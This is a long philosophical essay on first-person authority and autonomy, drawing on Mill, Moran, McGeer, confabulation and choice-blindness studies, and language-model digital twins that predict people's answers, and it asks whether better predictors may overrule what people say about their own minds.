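# First-person authority and autonomy as grounds for deference regardless of predictive accuracy

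## What would it mean to defer to someone for reasons other than their accuracy?

First-person authority is the special standing of what people say about their own minds. When a woman says that she is bored, or that she wants to go home, others presume it is true unless they have a good explanation of how she went wrong. Autonomy is the governing of one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four senses of the word from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: a capacity for self-government, the actual condition of governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. The literatures on first-person authority and autonomy are largely separate, but everyday practice combines them, since people usually leave someone the last word on what she thinks and wants, and on how her own life should go.

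Many philosophers think there is some reason to give a person the last word about herself even when a doctor or an old friend knows her better than she does. The familiar explanation for deferring to her, that people know themselves best, doesn't apply in such cases, and philosophers disagree about what the remaining reason is.

### Believing someone and letting them decide

An avowal is a sincere statement of one's own belief, wish, feeling or intention, made without consulting evidence about oneself, such as "I'd rather stay in Leeds." A choice settles what to do, as when the person who said this turns down a job in London. Because an avowal can be true or false, deferring to it means believing it. A choice can be foolish or rushed but not false, so deferring to it means acting on it, or at least not interfering.

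Believing what someone says about their own mind is different from letting them decide, and either can happen without the other. A father may completely believe his six-year-old when she says she wants to stay up until midnight, but still put her to bed. A man's friends may doubt him when he says he loves the woman he is about to marry, but none of them thinks they have the right to cancel the wedding. Evidence that people often misjudge their own minds therefore doesn't show, by itself, that someone else should make their decisions.

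Some statements about oneself are self-attributions rather than avowals. A woman might read her bank statements and conclude that she must care more about clothes than she had thought. She is reasoning from evidence, and an accountant could draw the same conclusion from it.

### Authority over belief and authority over action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority (hereafter "epistemic authority") from practical authority. A doctor making a diagnosis has epistemic authority. The diagnosis is a reason to believe something because the doctor is likely to be right. Someone with practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act.

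*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) offers a test for distinguishing deference to someone's expertise from deference to their right to make a demand. It makes sense to say, "I know no good will come of what you demand, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it," but not, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it." Mounting evidence against an expert's claim weakens the reason to believe it, whereas a demand from someone entitled to make it remains a reason to act even when complying will do no good.

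Groll's main case is a patient called Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the operation carries small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it's worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor should not operate. The doctor doesn't have to think Bob is right, and she may try to change his mind. But she may not weigh his refusal against his health, because the refusal excludes his own good from her decision about whether to operate.

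The idea of a reason that excludes other reasons comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Ordinary reasons count for or against doing something. *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons* (Sekine, 2026) explains an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons, which it defeats regardless of their weight. In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's schooling only by the boy's interests. Sending him to a private school would keep Colin from writing his book, which is a real reason against the school and might otherwise be decisive. The promise requires Colin to decide without considering that reason, even though it is as strong as before.

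Exclusion can have a limited scope. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction excludes an employee's thought that some other task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the thought that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, Bob's refusal can bar the surgeon from operating on him without giving Bob the power to order a different operation.

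Some people doubt that exclusionary reasons exist or that anyone needs them. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that ordinary reasons can do everything exclusionary reasons do in deliberation. On a view like that, Bob's refusal is a very strong ordinary reason. In most cases, treating it as ordinary or exclusionary gives the same answer. The answers differ when the stakes are high enough, because a large enough benefit outweighs any ordinary reason of finite weight, whereas an exclusionary reason rules out considering that benefit, however large it is.

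### Mill's argument from self-knowledge

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the accuracy explanation in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may not coerce competent adults for their own good. He reasoned that nearly everyone cares more about their own well-being than other people do, and that the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or misapplied. Mill concluded that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly.

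This argument is strong against public opinion or an official with a rulebook. It is much weaker against an adviser who knows the particular case, because such an adviser doesn't depend on general presumptions and may care a great deal about the person (Mill made an exception for "strong personal attachment").

In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds that Mill's argument depends on the premise that compulsion either fails to advance a person's interests or does more harm than good. That is a factual claim, and it may be true in some cases and false in others. Mill's contemporary James Fitzjames Stephen replied that nobody had proved that most adults know their interests as well, or pursue them as steadily, as the argument requires. A century later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. More recently,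 the objection has come from behavioural science. *Authors of Our Own Lives* describes two camps of policy thinkers, one that would ban harmful choices and one that would change how those choices are presented. Both start from the claim that biases lead people away from their own interests.

Mill knew there were exceptions. Dworkin quotes some from the *Principles of Political Economy*, where Mill says that those who most need education are poor judges of it, and that people who bind themselves irrevocably for the distant future lack the experience to judge reliably. In that book Mill therefore settled for a presumption against interference, which a strong enough case can overcome. But *On Liberty* contains an absolute prohibition. Dworkin attributes this to a second argument in the book, that living in one's own way has a worth that does not depend on choosing well.

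The claim about knowledge can also be narrowed. Perhaps a competent adult is the best judge only of her own good as she conceives it, and only once others have told her the publicly available facts. This version avoids many of the counterexamples because it doesn't require her to know more about medicine than her doctor does. But it is still a claim about who is more likely to be right, so it supports deference only as long as it is true.

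### Four grounds that do not depend on accuracy

Philosophers have proposed four other grounds for deference, which can be combined.

- **Making up one's mind.** When a person says what she believes or intends, she is normally settling the question for herself, and an observer who predicts her answer is doing something else.
- **Self-constitution.** People partly make themselves who they are by choosing and committing themselves, an idea whose most extreme form the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* finds in Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that human beings have no nature fixed in advance.
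- **The value of directing one's own life.** A life goes better, other things equal, when the person living it makes the decisions, including some of the bad ones.
- **The right to decide.** A competent adult is entitled to the final say over her own affairs, or in the words of *On Liberty*, over body and mind "the individual is sovereign".

### A person who is right 70% of the time

Suppose a woman faces a run of yes-or-no questions about what will suit her: this job, that flat, another year of evening classes. She gets 70% of them right. An adviser gets 90% right. Their errors are independent, so her being wrong on a question makes it no more or less likely that the adviser is. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are these:

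| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She is right** | 63 | 7 |
| **She is wrong** | 27 | 3 |

She and her adviser disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of them (79%). If only accuracy counts, the adviser's answer should prevail in every disagreement. She should think so too if she knows both track records, because the 79% already accounts for her disagreement. A conflict remains only if she hears the advice and doesn't change her mind. She may distrust the adviser's record, think this case is unusual, or just not want to live by someone else's answers.

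Suppose each error is a loss of *L* to her, and deciding for herself has a value *v* whenever she and the adviser disagree. In those cases, her expected loss is about 0.79*L* if she follows her own view and about 0.21*L* if she follows the adviser's. She should still decide for herself when *v* is greater than the difference, about 0.59*L*. If choosing the wrong flat would be as bad for her as losing £1,000, choosing it herself has to be worth more than about £590 to her.

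That threshold depends on the assumptions. If the adviser is wrong only on questions that she also gets wrong, they disagree on just 20 questions in 100, the adviser is right on all 20, and *v* has to exceed *L*. If instead the value lies in running her own affairs generally, including the questions on which they agree, she gains *v* 100 times and makes 20 extra errors, so *v* only has to exceed 0.2*L*.

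Economists have tried to measure something like *v*. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what participants believed about their chances, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. A premium of that size would not come close to justifying the woman's decision, because if being right is worth *L*, she gives up about three quarters of her expected gain by overruling the adviser. But people may well care more about choosing their career or where they live than about controlling a bet on a quiz.

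Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), designed an experiment to separate the wish to choose from any practical advantage of choosing. A majority still valued having the choice, but a substantial minority were averse to it. For someone in that minority, *v* may be negative, which makes the adviser's case stronger than accuracy alone would. These experiments measure what people prefer, not whether control over one's life is worth having, and a person could be as wrong about *v* as about the flat.

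If she has a right to decide, the calculation does not settle the matter, because the size of *L* is not the adviser's to weigh, and not because *v* has become enormous. In the same way, Bob's health was not a reason his doctor could use for operating on him. Groll calls a will like Bob's structurally decisive, as opposed to only substantially decisive, which means that others follow it because doing so turns out best for the person. The woman can still do the sum herself, find it convincing, and hand the decision over. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* rejects ranking a person's right above her good in this way, and argues for returning to the broadly utilitarian side of Mill, where the costs and benefits count again.

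The ideas of making up one's mind and of self-constitution raise a different problem for the example. A 70% success rate presupposes a correct answer that doesn't depend on what she says. There may be such an answer to whether the job will suit her, but there may be no answer to whether she intends to take it until she has made up her mind.

### Informing, advising, refusing to help, and overruling

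An adviser who knows better still has to choose how to act on what he knows. He can inform her that most people leave the London firm within a year, or advise her to turn the job down. He can refuse to help, for example by not lending her the deposit on a flat in London. Or he can overrule her by ringing the firm and withdrawing her application.

Epistemic authority gives him a reason to speak and her a reason to listen. To withdraw the application, he would need practical authority over her. Raz thought superior judgment could sometimes give someone that authority, while Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, thinks it cannot do so by itself.

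Mill objects to overruling a person's judgment. Others may offer him considerations, and even "obtrude" them, so long as "he himself is the final judge". Mill also lets people avoid someone they think a fool, and pass him over when handing out optional favours. Dworkin draws a similar line in law. Requiring lenders to state the true rate of interest gives borrowers information and is not paternalistic, while capping the rate stops them from taking a loan they might want.

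Some cases are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism to include omissions, so a doctor can interfere with a patient by withholding her diagnosis. The patient still makes her own decisions, but without knowing her condition. The entry also discusses a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. His motive is the same as the doctor's, but the child had no claim to the inheritance, and it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. "Nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice appears to them, are also hard to classify as a group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts both warnings and subliminal messages as nudges. Subliminal messages are much closer to overruling people than warnings are, because they don't give people anything to consider.

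An argument against one of these acts may therefore not apply to the others. Bob's right to refuse surgery, for example, is no objection to a doctor who argues with him all afternoon. The idea that people make up their own minds, however, applies to a friend who never interferes with anything but answers "I don't want to go" with "Yes, you do."

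## Why do we take people's word about their own minds?

A woman says she doesn't want to go to a party, and her friend answers, "Yes, you do." He might be right. She may have moped through every evening she spent at home last month. But most people would think he owes her something more, such as an explanation of why she would say she didn't want to go if she did.

*There's Something About Authority* (Doyle, 2021) defines first-person authority in terms of a presumption that people's statements about their current, conscious states of mind are true. Listeners may justifiably drop the presumption only if they have evidence that the statement is false and evidence for an explanation of how the speaker went wrong. Statements about other people don't require such an explanation. Suppose someone tells you that a mutual friend, Tom, is upset because the Houston Astros lost last night. If you know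 that Tom has no interest in baseball, you can reject the report without any idea of how the speaker came to make it. But if the speaker says, "I want a cup of coffee," and you know that he never drinks coffee, you have some evidence that he is wrong, yet you should still take him at his word unless you can explain the mistake. He might be drunk, deceiving himself, or trying to fit in with people who drink coffee.

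Doyle adds the demand for an explanation because a presumption of truth alone wouldn't distinguish what people say about their own minds from what they say about other things. If a stranger tells you that the 9.15 isn't running, you are normally entitled to believe her too. Doyle also separates authority from two claims that philosophers often confuse with it: that people are more likely to have knowledge of their own minds than of other people's, and that they get this knowledge by a method nobody else can use. Even if only you can use introspection to learn about your own mind, it might often be wrong.

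### Is there anything special to explain?

In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Barz (2023) doubts that any definition of first-person authority is both true and philosophically interesting. His main case against Doyle is Ralph, a philosophy professor who says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent. Ralph passes women over for jobs and demands more proof of their competence, so everyone who knows him can see he doesn't believe it. Doyle had already discussed Ralph and thought listeners would usually have an explanation for his claim, since admitting to sexist beliefs can seriously harm a person's social standing. Barz changes the case so that Ralph is equally likely to be lying to keep his colleagues' respect or deceiving himself to protect his self-image.

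If Doyle's definition requires a specific explanation of Ralph's mistake, nobody has one, and it is absurd that everyone must therefore keep taking him at his word. If it requires only that some explanation exist, the requirement adds nothing, because every mistake has a cause and evidence that Ralph is wrong is already evidence that something led him astray. That leaves only the ordinary presumption, which also covers statements about Tom.

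Barz also rejects Benjamin Winokur's proposal that a person's own word gives a listener more justification than anyone else's does. In one version of Barz's example, Susan tells Herold that she has a toothache. In another, Peggy tells him that Susan has one. Barz argues that Herold would need the same further evidence in both versions to be as sure as possible (Susan's groans, visible decay and a brain scan), so he must have started with the same degree of justification. But the example shows only that the further evidence would be enough in both versions. Herold could still have started with more justification when he heard it from Susan.

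The dilemma about Ralph is a better argument, and it may refute Doyle's wording. Still, anyone who rejects Ralph's word has to think that he is either insincere or deceiving himself. Someone can be wrong about Tom through bad luck or outdated information, but people can't normally say "I was misinformed" about whether they want coffee. Contradicting an avowal therefore casts doubt on the speaker's honesty or self-knowledge. This differs from correcting him about a friend, and the difference needs explaining even if nobody can state the presumption to Barz's satisfaction.

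### Watching one's own mind

The traditional explanation is that people can observe their own minds and nobody else can. *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (McGeer, 2007) describes this model as one on which beliefs and feelings already exist and the problem is how their owner finds out about them. Most philosophers now describe this access as a mechanism below the level of thought, rather than an inner eye. The mechanism tracks a person's states and gives her beliefs about them, much as people can sense the position of their own limbs. Nobody else has such a connection to her mind, so listeners defer to her as they would to the only witness of an accident.

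This is Mill's argument from self-knowledge applied to a narrower subject. Like Mill's, it fails if someone else knows as much as the person does. Parrott's *Expressing First-Person Authority* cites psychological research suggesting that close friends and relatives often know a person's attitudes about as well as she does.

Parrott also finds two differences between deferring to avowals and deferring to experts. One is that two experts can have an equal claim to deference. If two mechanics know Subaru engines equally well, a customer has no more reason to defer to one than to the other. But suppose a telepath could read a woman's beliefs as accurately as she can state them (the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example). Parrott thinks listeners would still owe her a deference they didn't owe the telepath.

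Experts also gain credibility by citing evidence. A mechanic who says the timing belt has failed is easier to believe once he adds that 90% of Subarus need a new one after 150,000 miles. But suppose a man says he believes a colleague is out to get him. He adds that his therapist has diagnosed him as paranoid and that he has caught himself watching people at work, but admits he has no reason to think anyone is out to get him. The more evidence of this sort he gives, the less reason his listeners have to just take his word for what he believes.

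Parrott doesn't treat these differences as proof. A defender of inner observation can reply that nobody else could ever know a person's mind as well as she does, so the problem of the equally expert telepath never arises. But McGeer takes a stronger argument from the philosopher Richard Moran, about a person who observes all her own beliefs and desires without error but can't affect them. She watches a wish to leave her husband grow into a plan, and whether she thinks it is a good idea makes no difference. A telepath who read her mind would be in the same position. Something would be badly wrong with her, though not with the telepath, who is only observing someone else's mind.

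The argument doesn't prove that people never observe their own minds. McGeer considers the reply that the model's defenders only meant to explain why people know themselves better than others do, and could add a separate power of control. But then that power, not better observation, would distinguish a person from the telepath.

### Making up one's mind

Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) tries to say what the perfect observer lacks. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) starts by distinguishing the question "What was I about to do?" from "What am I going to do now?" Someone who has walked into the kitchen and forgotten why asks the first question, which Moran calls theoretical, to discover an intention she already had. Answering the second, which he calls deliberative, means forming an intention, for example to cook or to order a takeaway.

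People can treat questions about their beliefs as deliberative too. The philosopher Gareth Evans gives the example of a woman who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war. She thinks about armies and treaties, as she would if asked whether there will be a war, rather than examining herself. She answers "Do I believe it?" by answering "Is it true?", which Moran calls "transparency". He reserves "avowal" for statements that people reach this way.

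It ought to seem strange that a person can find out whether she believes there will be a war by considering how likely war is, since nobody would study troop movements to find out what her neighbour believes. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, argues that this procedure is legitimate only if her reasons for thinking that there will be a war actually determine whether she believes it. If they do, she doesn't have to do anything more to acquire the belief once she has weighed them. Nobody else can settle her beliefs this way, because even a telepath who studied the same troop movements would settle only his own.

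An avowal also commits the speaker. If she says she believes that war is coming, she has taken a position on the war, and others can ask for her reasons or try to show her that she is wrong. This is why "I believe it's raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd although both halves could be true, a puzzle that philosophers call Moore's paradox. Moran sees a similar lack of commitment in an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A host who says "I believe I hope you'll come" doesn't make anyone feel welcome, even if she adds that she is quite certain of it.

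Moran's most developed case in the book is a patient in psychoanalysis. Her analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence have convinced her that she feels betrayed by a man she knows. But when she thinks about him and what he did, she can't find any betrayal. She can report the feeling ("I must feel betrayed by him") but she can't avow it. Even if the analyst is right and she never doubts it, she can speak for the feeling no better than if it were someone else's, because what she thinks about the man has no effect on it. She needs her feelings to respond again to her own judgment about whether he betrayed her, and learning more facts about herself won't restore that.

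In a case like this, other people should believe the analyst's evidence over the patient's denials, and Moran does not dispute this. He suggests that the main idea behind a person's first-person authority may be that "it is his business what he thinks about something", rather than that he always knows best what he thinks.

Moran claims only that people can sometimes come to believe something by weighing reasons and reaching a conclusion, and he calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". He denies that people choose their beliefs or reason their way to most of them. People form most beliefs without deliberation, and someone who looks round her kitchen can't help believing that the kettle is there.

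Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, thinks Moran's account leaves a gap. Concluding that war is unlikely is different from knowing that one believes it, and Moran himself says that people usually draw conclusions without reflecting that they now have a new belief. So deliberation can't fully explain how they know what they believe. The account also risks a regress. A woman who deliberates uses other beliefs as her reasons, and if she can know those only by deliberating about them too, she can never begin.

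Even if Moran can fill that gap, it isn't obvious why a person's power to settle her own attitudes should give anyone else a reason to believe what she says about them. Parrott answers that when a woman says "I intend to take the job", she is expressing her authority over an intention that only she can form. But listeners can rely on this only if her conclusions usually settle what she believes and intends. Accuracy therefore still matters, but it depends more on her following through on her conclusions than on her observing her own mind well.

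An adviser who predicts her decisions nine times out of ten doesn't thereby share this authority. His forecast is like the coin in another of Moran's examples, in which a man who can't decide whether to take a job tosses a coin and gets heads, for taking it. He tosses it again "to make sure". The second toss gives him no information, because the first one meant something only as long as he was prepared to abide by it. In the same way, a forecast that she will take the job settles whether to take it only if she lets it.

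### Living up to what one says

McGeer agrees with Moran that people have authority over their minds because they help to make them, but she thinks he leaves out much of the work this involves. To believe or want something is to have a complicated set of dispositions to think, feel and act, and a judgement may not produce all of them. For example, a trainee pilot may know that in some conditions she must trust her instruments over her bodily sensations, but still find the sensations very hard to resist. She would therefore be wise to arrange for a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot.

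For McGeer, saying what one thinks is partly a commitment. People depend on one another's statements about themselves to know what to expect, and they hold one another to those statements. If a man says that he isn't angry and then slams the door, he can apologise, admit that he was angry after all, or explain that the wind caught it. McGeer thinks that first-person authority lies largely in this ability to bring words and conduct back into line. A friend who asks about the door may therefore be giving him a chance to exercise his authority, and isn't denying it. It also seems to follow that people can have more or less of this authority. If someone has announced every January for ten years that she has decided to leave her job, but has always stayed, her colleagues can stop planning for her departure without needing a theory of self-deception.

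McGeer disagrees with Moran about methods of changing one's own attitudes. Moran accepts that people can do this through training, drugs or the help of friends, but he thinks that a desire produced in this way is "inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it". McGeer responds with an example from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. The vicar, Farebrother, loves Mary Garth but has pleaded with her on behalf of Fred Vincy, who hopes to marry her. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He doesn't trust his resolve to hold by itself, so he confesses the temptation to Fred, which warns Fred and makes it harder for Farebrother to give in.

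The banker Bulstrode needs no such devices, because his conclusions lead directly to conviction and action. But he has convinced himself that God's cause requires whatever he wants, and he eventually lets a servant mishandle the care of a sick enemy. McGeer finds in Moran an ideal in which a person's reasoning settles his attitudes without further management. Bulstrode meets this ideal and Farebrother falls short of it, yet most readers would rather take Farebrother's word.

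These examples weaken the ideal more than they weaken Moran's account of authority. In his replies to earlier critics, he had already agreed that people can take an outsider's view of themselves without evading responsibility. He accepts an example from one of those critics, Jane Heal, in which someone asked to take on a burdensome task remembers a past failure and asks whether she can be trusted this time. But Bulstrode is a problem for anyone who defers to avowals, because he sincerely avows motives that are not the ones driving him. He sees no conflict between his reasoning and his desires, so he is unlikely to find the mistake unless other people point it out.

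### Expressing a feeling

Making up one's mind can't explain why people believe someone who says "My tooth hurts", because nobody decides to have a toothache. Expressivists start from cases like this. *Expression and Meaning* sets out the simple version of their view, in which "I'm in pain" is like a moan or a grimace and doesn't report anything. Nobody asks a person who winces for evidence, which would explain why nobody asks for it when she says that it hurts. But unlike a moan, "I'm in pain" can be true or false, and it seems to mean the same about her as "She's in pain" does when her dentist says it.

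In *Speaking My Mind*, Bar-On keeps the comparison with moaning but avoids this result. She thinks the sentence does describe a state of mind, but a person who sincerely utters it also directly expresses that state, as she might by wincing. David Finkelstein, another expressivist, denies both that people detect their states of mind and that they create them by describing them. He thinks a woman is the best person to ask how she feels for much the same reason that her face is the best one to look at to see how she feels.

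Expressivism also covers some cases that Moran's procedure gets wrong. Bar-On imagines standing in front of a bulldog, judging that there is nothing to fear but feeling very scared anyway. If she answered "Am I scared?" by considering only the dog, she would get the wrong answer. Moran can say that a fear like this isn't up to her, so she can't avow it in his sense. But her friends would take her word for it as readily as they would if the dog were snarling, so his account can't fully explain why we believe what people say about their own minds.

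Parrott objects that expressivists never show why listeners are justified in deferring. Comparing what people say about their minds to facial expressions also gives little reason to defer to them over a better-informed adviser. Facial expressions can mislead, and Bar-On herself allows that someone can express pain without expressing any pain of her own. If we believe a woman who says she is in pain for the same reason we believe her wince, it is hard to see why her word should outweigh a more reliable sign of pain, if someone found one.

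### What the authority covers

No single explanation works for everything that people say about themselves.

| What she says | What makes it true | Why others might take her word |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the tunnel is quicker" | Her own conclusion about the route | She has made up her mind |
| "I'm taking the job" (as a decision) | Her decision | She has decided, and others can hold her to it |
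| "I want to change jobs" | A desire that depends on her view of the jobs | Her reasons largely settle what she wants |
| "My tooth hurts" | The pain | She is expressing it |
| "I'm feeling low" | Her mood | She is expressing it, though others may notice first |
| "I'm a patient person" | Years of conduct | She has seen a lot of it, but so has her family |
| "I'll be bored by March" | How she feels in March | Her past forecasts were good, if they were |

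Doyle's definition covers only current, conscious states, so it leaves out the last two rows. Parrott excludes sensations from his account and cites some evidence that people use one mental system to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others and another for feelings.

Some desires, such as hunger and tiredness, simply come over people. Moran compares them to a broken leg or an obstacle in the road. Other desires, such as wanting to learn French or change jobs, depend on what a person thinks is good about what she wants. If she learns that a new job involves heavier lifting and more toxic surroundings than her current one, she will probably stop wanting it. If she still wants it but sees nothing good in it, the desire will puzzle her, and her word about it will have the same standing as her word about hunger.

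Statements of intention are easy to mistake for forecasts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that if a man says "I am going to bed at midnight", someone who answers "You won't, you never keep such resolutions" hasn't contradicted him. To contradict him, the other person would have to say something like "You won't, because I'm going to stop you." Moran adds that the man can't ignore his record. It would be evasive to reply, "True, I never do, but I'm going to bed at midnight." Listeners can therefore accept what he says about his intention without expecting him to carry it out.

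Wanting something is easy to confuse with expecting it to make one happy. Suppose a woman says of a job in London, "I want this," and then, "This will make me happy." The first statement is an avowal, and her desire depends on her reasons. An adviser can criticise those reasons, but if he tells her that she doesn't really want the job, he should be able to explain how she went wrong, perhaps that she is trying to please her father. The second statement is a forecast of how she will feel next year, and she can't make it true by concluding that it is. The adviser needs only better evidence to contradict it, such as the fact that most people leave the firm within a year, or that she was miserable the last time she lived far from her family.

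His evidence may change what she wants, because people often want things they expect to make them happier, but it has to change her mind first. Even if the job would make her miserable and she wants to be happy, it doesn't follow that she doesn't want the job, because people often want things that are bad for them. She may accept his forecast and still want the job because she thinks the work matters more than how she will feel. He might then think she is making a mistake, even though they agree about how she will feel and what she wants.

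## Can better evidence about a person's mind overrule what they say?

Someone who contradicts an avowal is supposed to have some idea of how the speaker went wrong. Psychologists have been collecting such ideas for about fifty years, and have found people misreporting why they chose something, what they chose, and perhaps what they now think. These mistakes don't all threaten avowals equally, since a woman can be wrong about why she prefers one coat to another without being wrong that she prefers it.

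### Wrong about why

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

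In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Nisbett and Wilson had picked some of the pairs to prompt particular answers. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. The prompts raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students explained their choice of Tide by saying that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students thought the pairs had probably affected their answers.

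Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to outsiders, who guessed what would influence people in that situation. The guesses were much like the participants' own reports, including the mistaken ones. This suggests that the participants were using the same general theories they would apply to a stranger, such as that shoppers pick the best-made stockings, rather than observing the causes of their choices.

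Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, doubt that the shoppers were wrong. Suppose a woman examines the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She will end up with the pair on the right, but she has been comparing quality all along, and position has affected her choice only by determining which pair she examined last. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, found that people choosing between options with several attributes could often report quite accurately how they had weighed the attributes.

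According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Wilson later accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases". The studies concern unconscious causes and don't test whether people know their current states of mind.

A shopper who says "I like this pair best" may therefore be right even if she can't explain why. But the studies could be a problem for Moran, who thinks that people can speak for their beliefs and desires because their reasons determine them. If people invent their reasons afterwards, those reasons don't determine what they believe or want. The stocking study is weak evidence that people do this, because identical stockings give a shopper no good reason to prefer any pair. Nobody has shown that she would choose a torn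 pair because it was on the right. Still, many important choices are between options that are about equally good, and a woman choosing between two decent jobs may be like the shopper.

### Defending a choice one never made

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall used a conjuring trick to get people to explain choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on three of these he had secretly swapped it for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had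 suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained their "choice", sometimes by citing features that only the rejected woman had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

Hall and Johansson call this choice blindness. It is clearly a mistake about a choice made a few seconds earlier, but it may not be a mistake about a present preference. A man who looks at the photograph in his hand and says "She's radiant" may well find her radiant. The experimenter asked him why he chose her, but he seems to have answered what is attractive about her instead. Looking at the photograph is a sensible way to answer that question, but he can't learn from it what he was thinking when he chose.

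Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions, which might seem to matter more than faces. They gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed two of the statements after people had rated them. Someone who had agreed that a practice should be banned might then appear to have agreed that it should be allowed. When the participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said.

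There are at least three ways to interpret this. People may have kept their original opinions and been wrong about what they thought when they defended the opposite. They may have had no settled opinion either time. Or they may have changed their minds when they thought about the statement in front of them, in which case they reported their opinions correctly both times. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) gives some support to the third interpretation. Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers about political issues and asked them to rate the same issues again a week later. Their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to argue for them.

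That result should worry anyone who wants advisers to correct what people say about their own minds. If a trusted adviser tells a woman that she has never really liked her job, she may look for reasons why, find some, and come to dislike it. His claim was false when he made it but will later seem perceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which Kate trusts her mother but her therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, and so has a false belief about herself.

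Attention also makes a large difference. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, they detected 80% of the swaps. So people can often avoid mistakes like these, though not with the quick answers they normally give. A friend who thinks someone is wrong about himself might therefore do better to ask him careful questions than to contradict him.

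### Predicting what people will say

Researchers have built language-model "digital twins" of particular people and compared their answers with those people's own. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and repeated some of the questions later. The twins were about 72% accurate, while the participants' own earlier answers predicted their later ones with about 82% accuracy, so the twins did about 88% as well. New questions were much harder to predict. Across the 19 studies and 164 outcomes in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), the average correlation between twins' and people's answers was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped to predict how people differed from each other, but didn't help much to predict a given person's exact answer.

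Better models will presumably raise these figures, but they are easy to misread. A woman who gives different answers in March and April may have been careless, or she may have changed her mind and been right both times, so her consistency does not limit how well she knew her mind in March. These researchers also score the twins against what people say. A twin with a perfect score would always agree with the woman it models, so it would never give anyone a reason to think she was wrong. To correct what she says about her own mind, an adviser needs other evidence, such as what she does.

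### Being told one's own mind by an algorithm

Suppose a man says he is no longer in love with his ex-wife. A program that has analysed ten years of his messages gives a 94% probability that he still loves her. Should his sister believe the program?

In *Listening to Algorithms* (2024), Doyle starts from the thought that leaving questions about one's own mind to AI is somehow out of place. He compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence.

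The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's example of the gatecrashers shows why statistical evidence makes people uneasy in court. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, and there is no other evidence about him. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and in a civil case the organisers only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks they should win. Many people would still object if only ten had paid and the probability were 99%, even though courts are probably wrong more than 1% of the time when they rely on witnesses.

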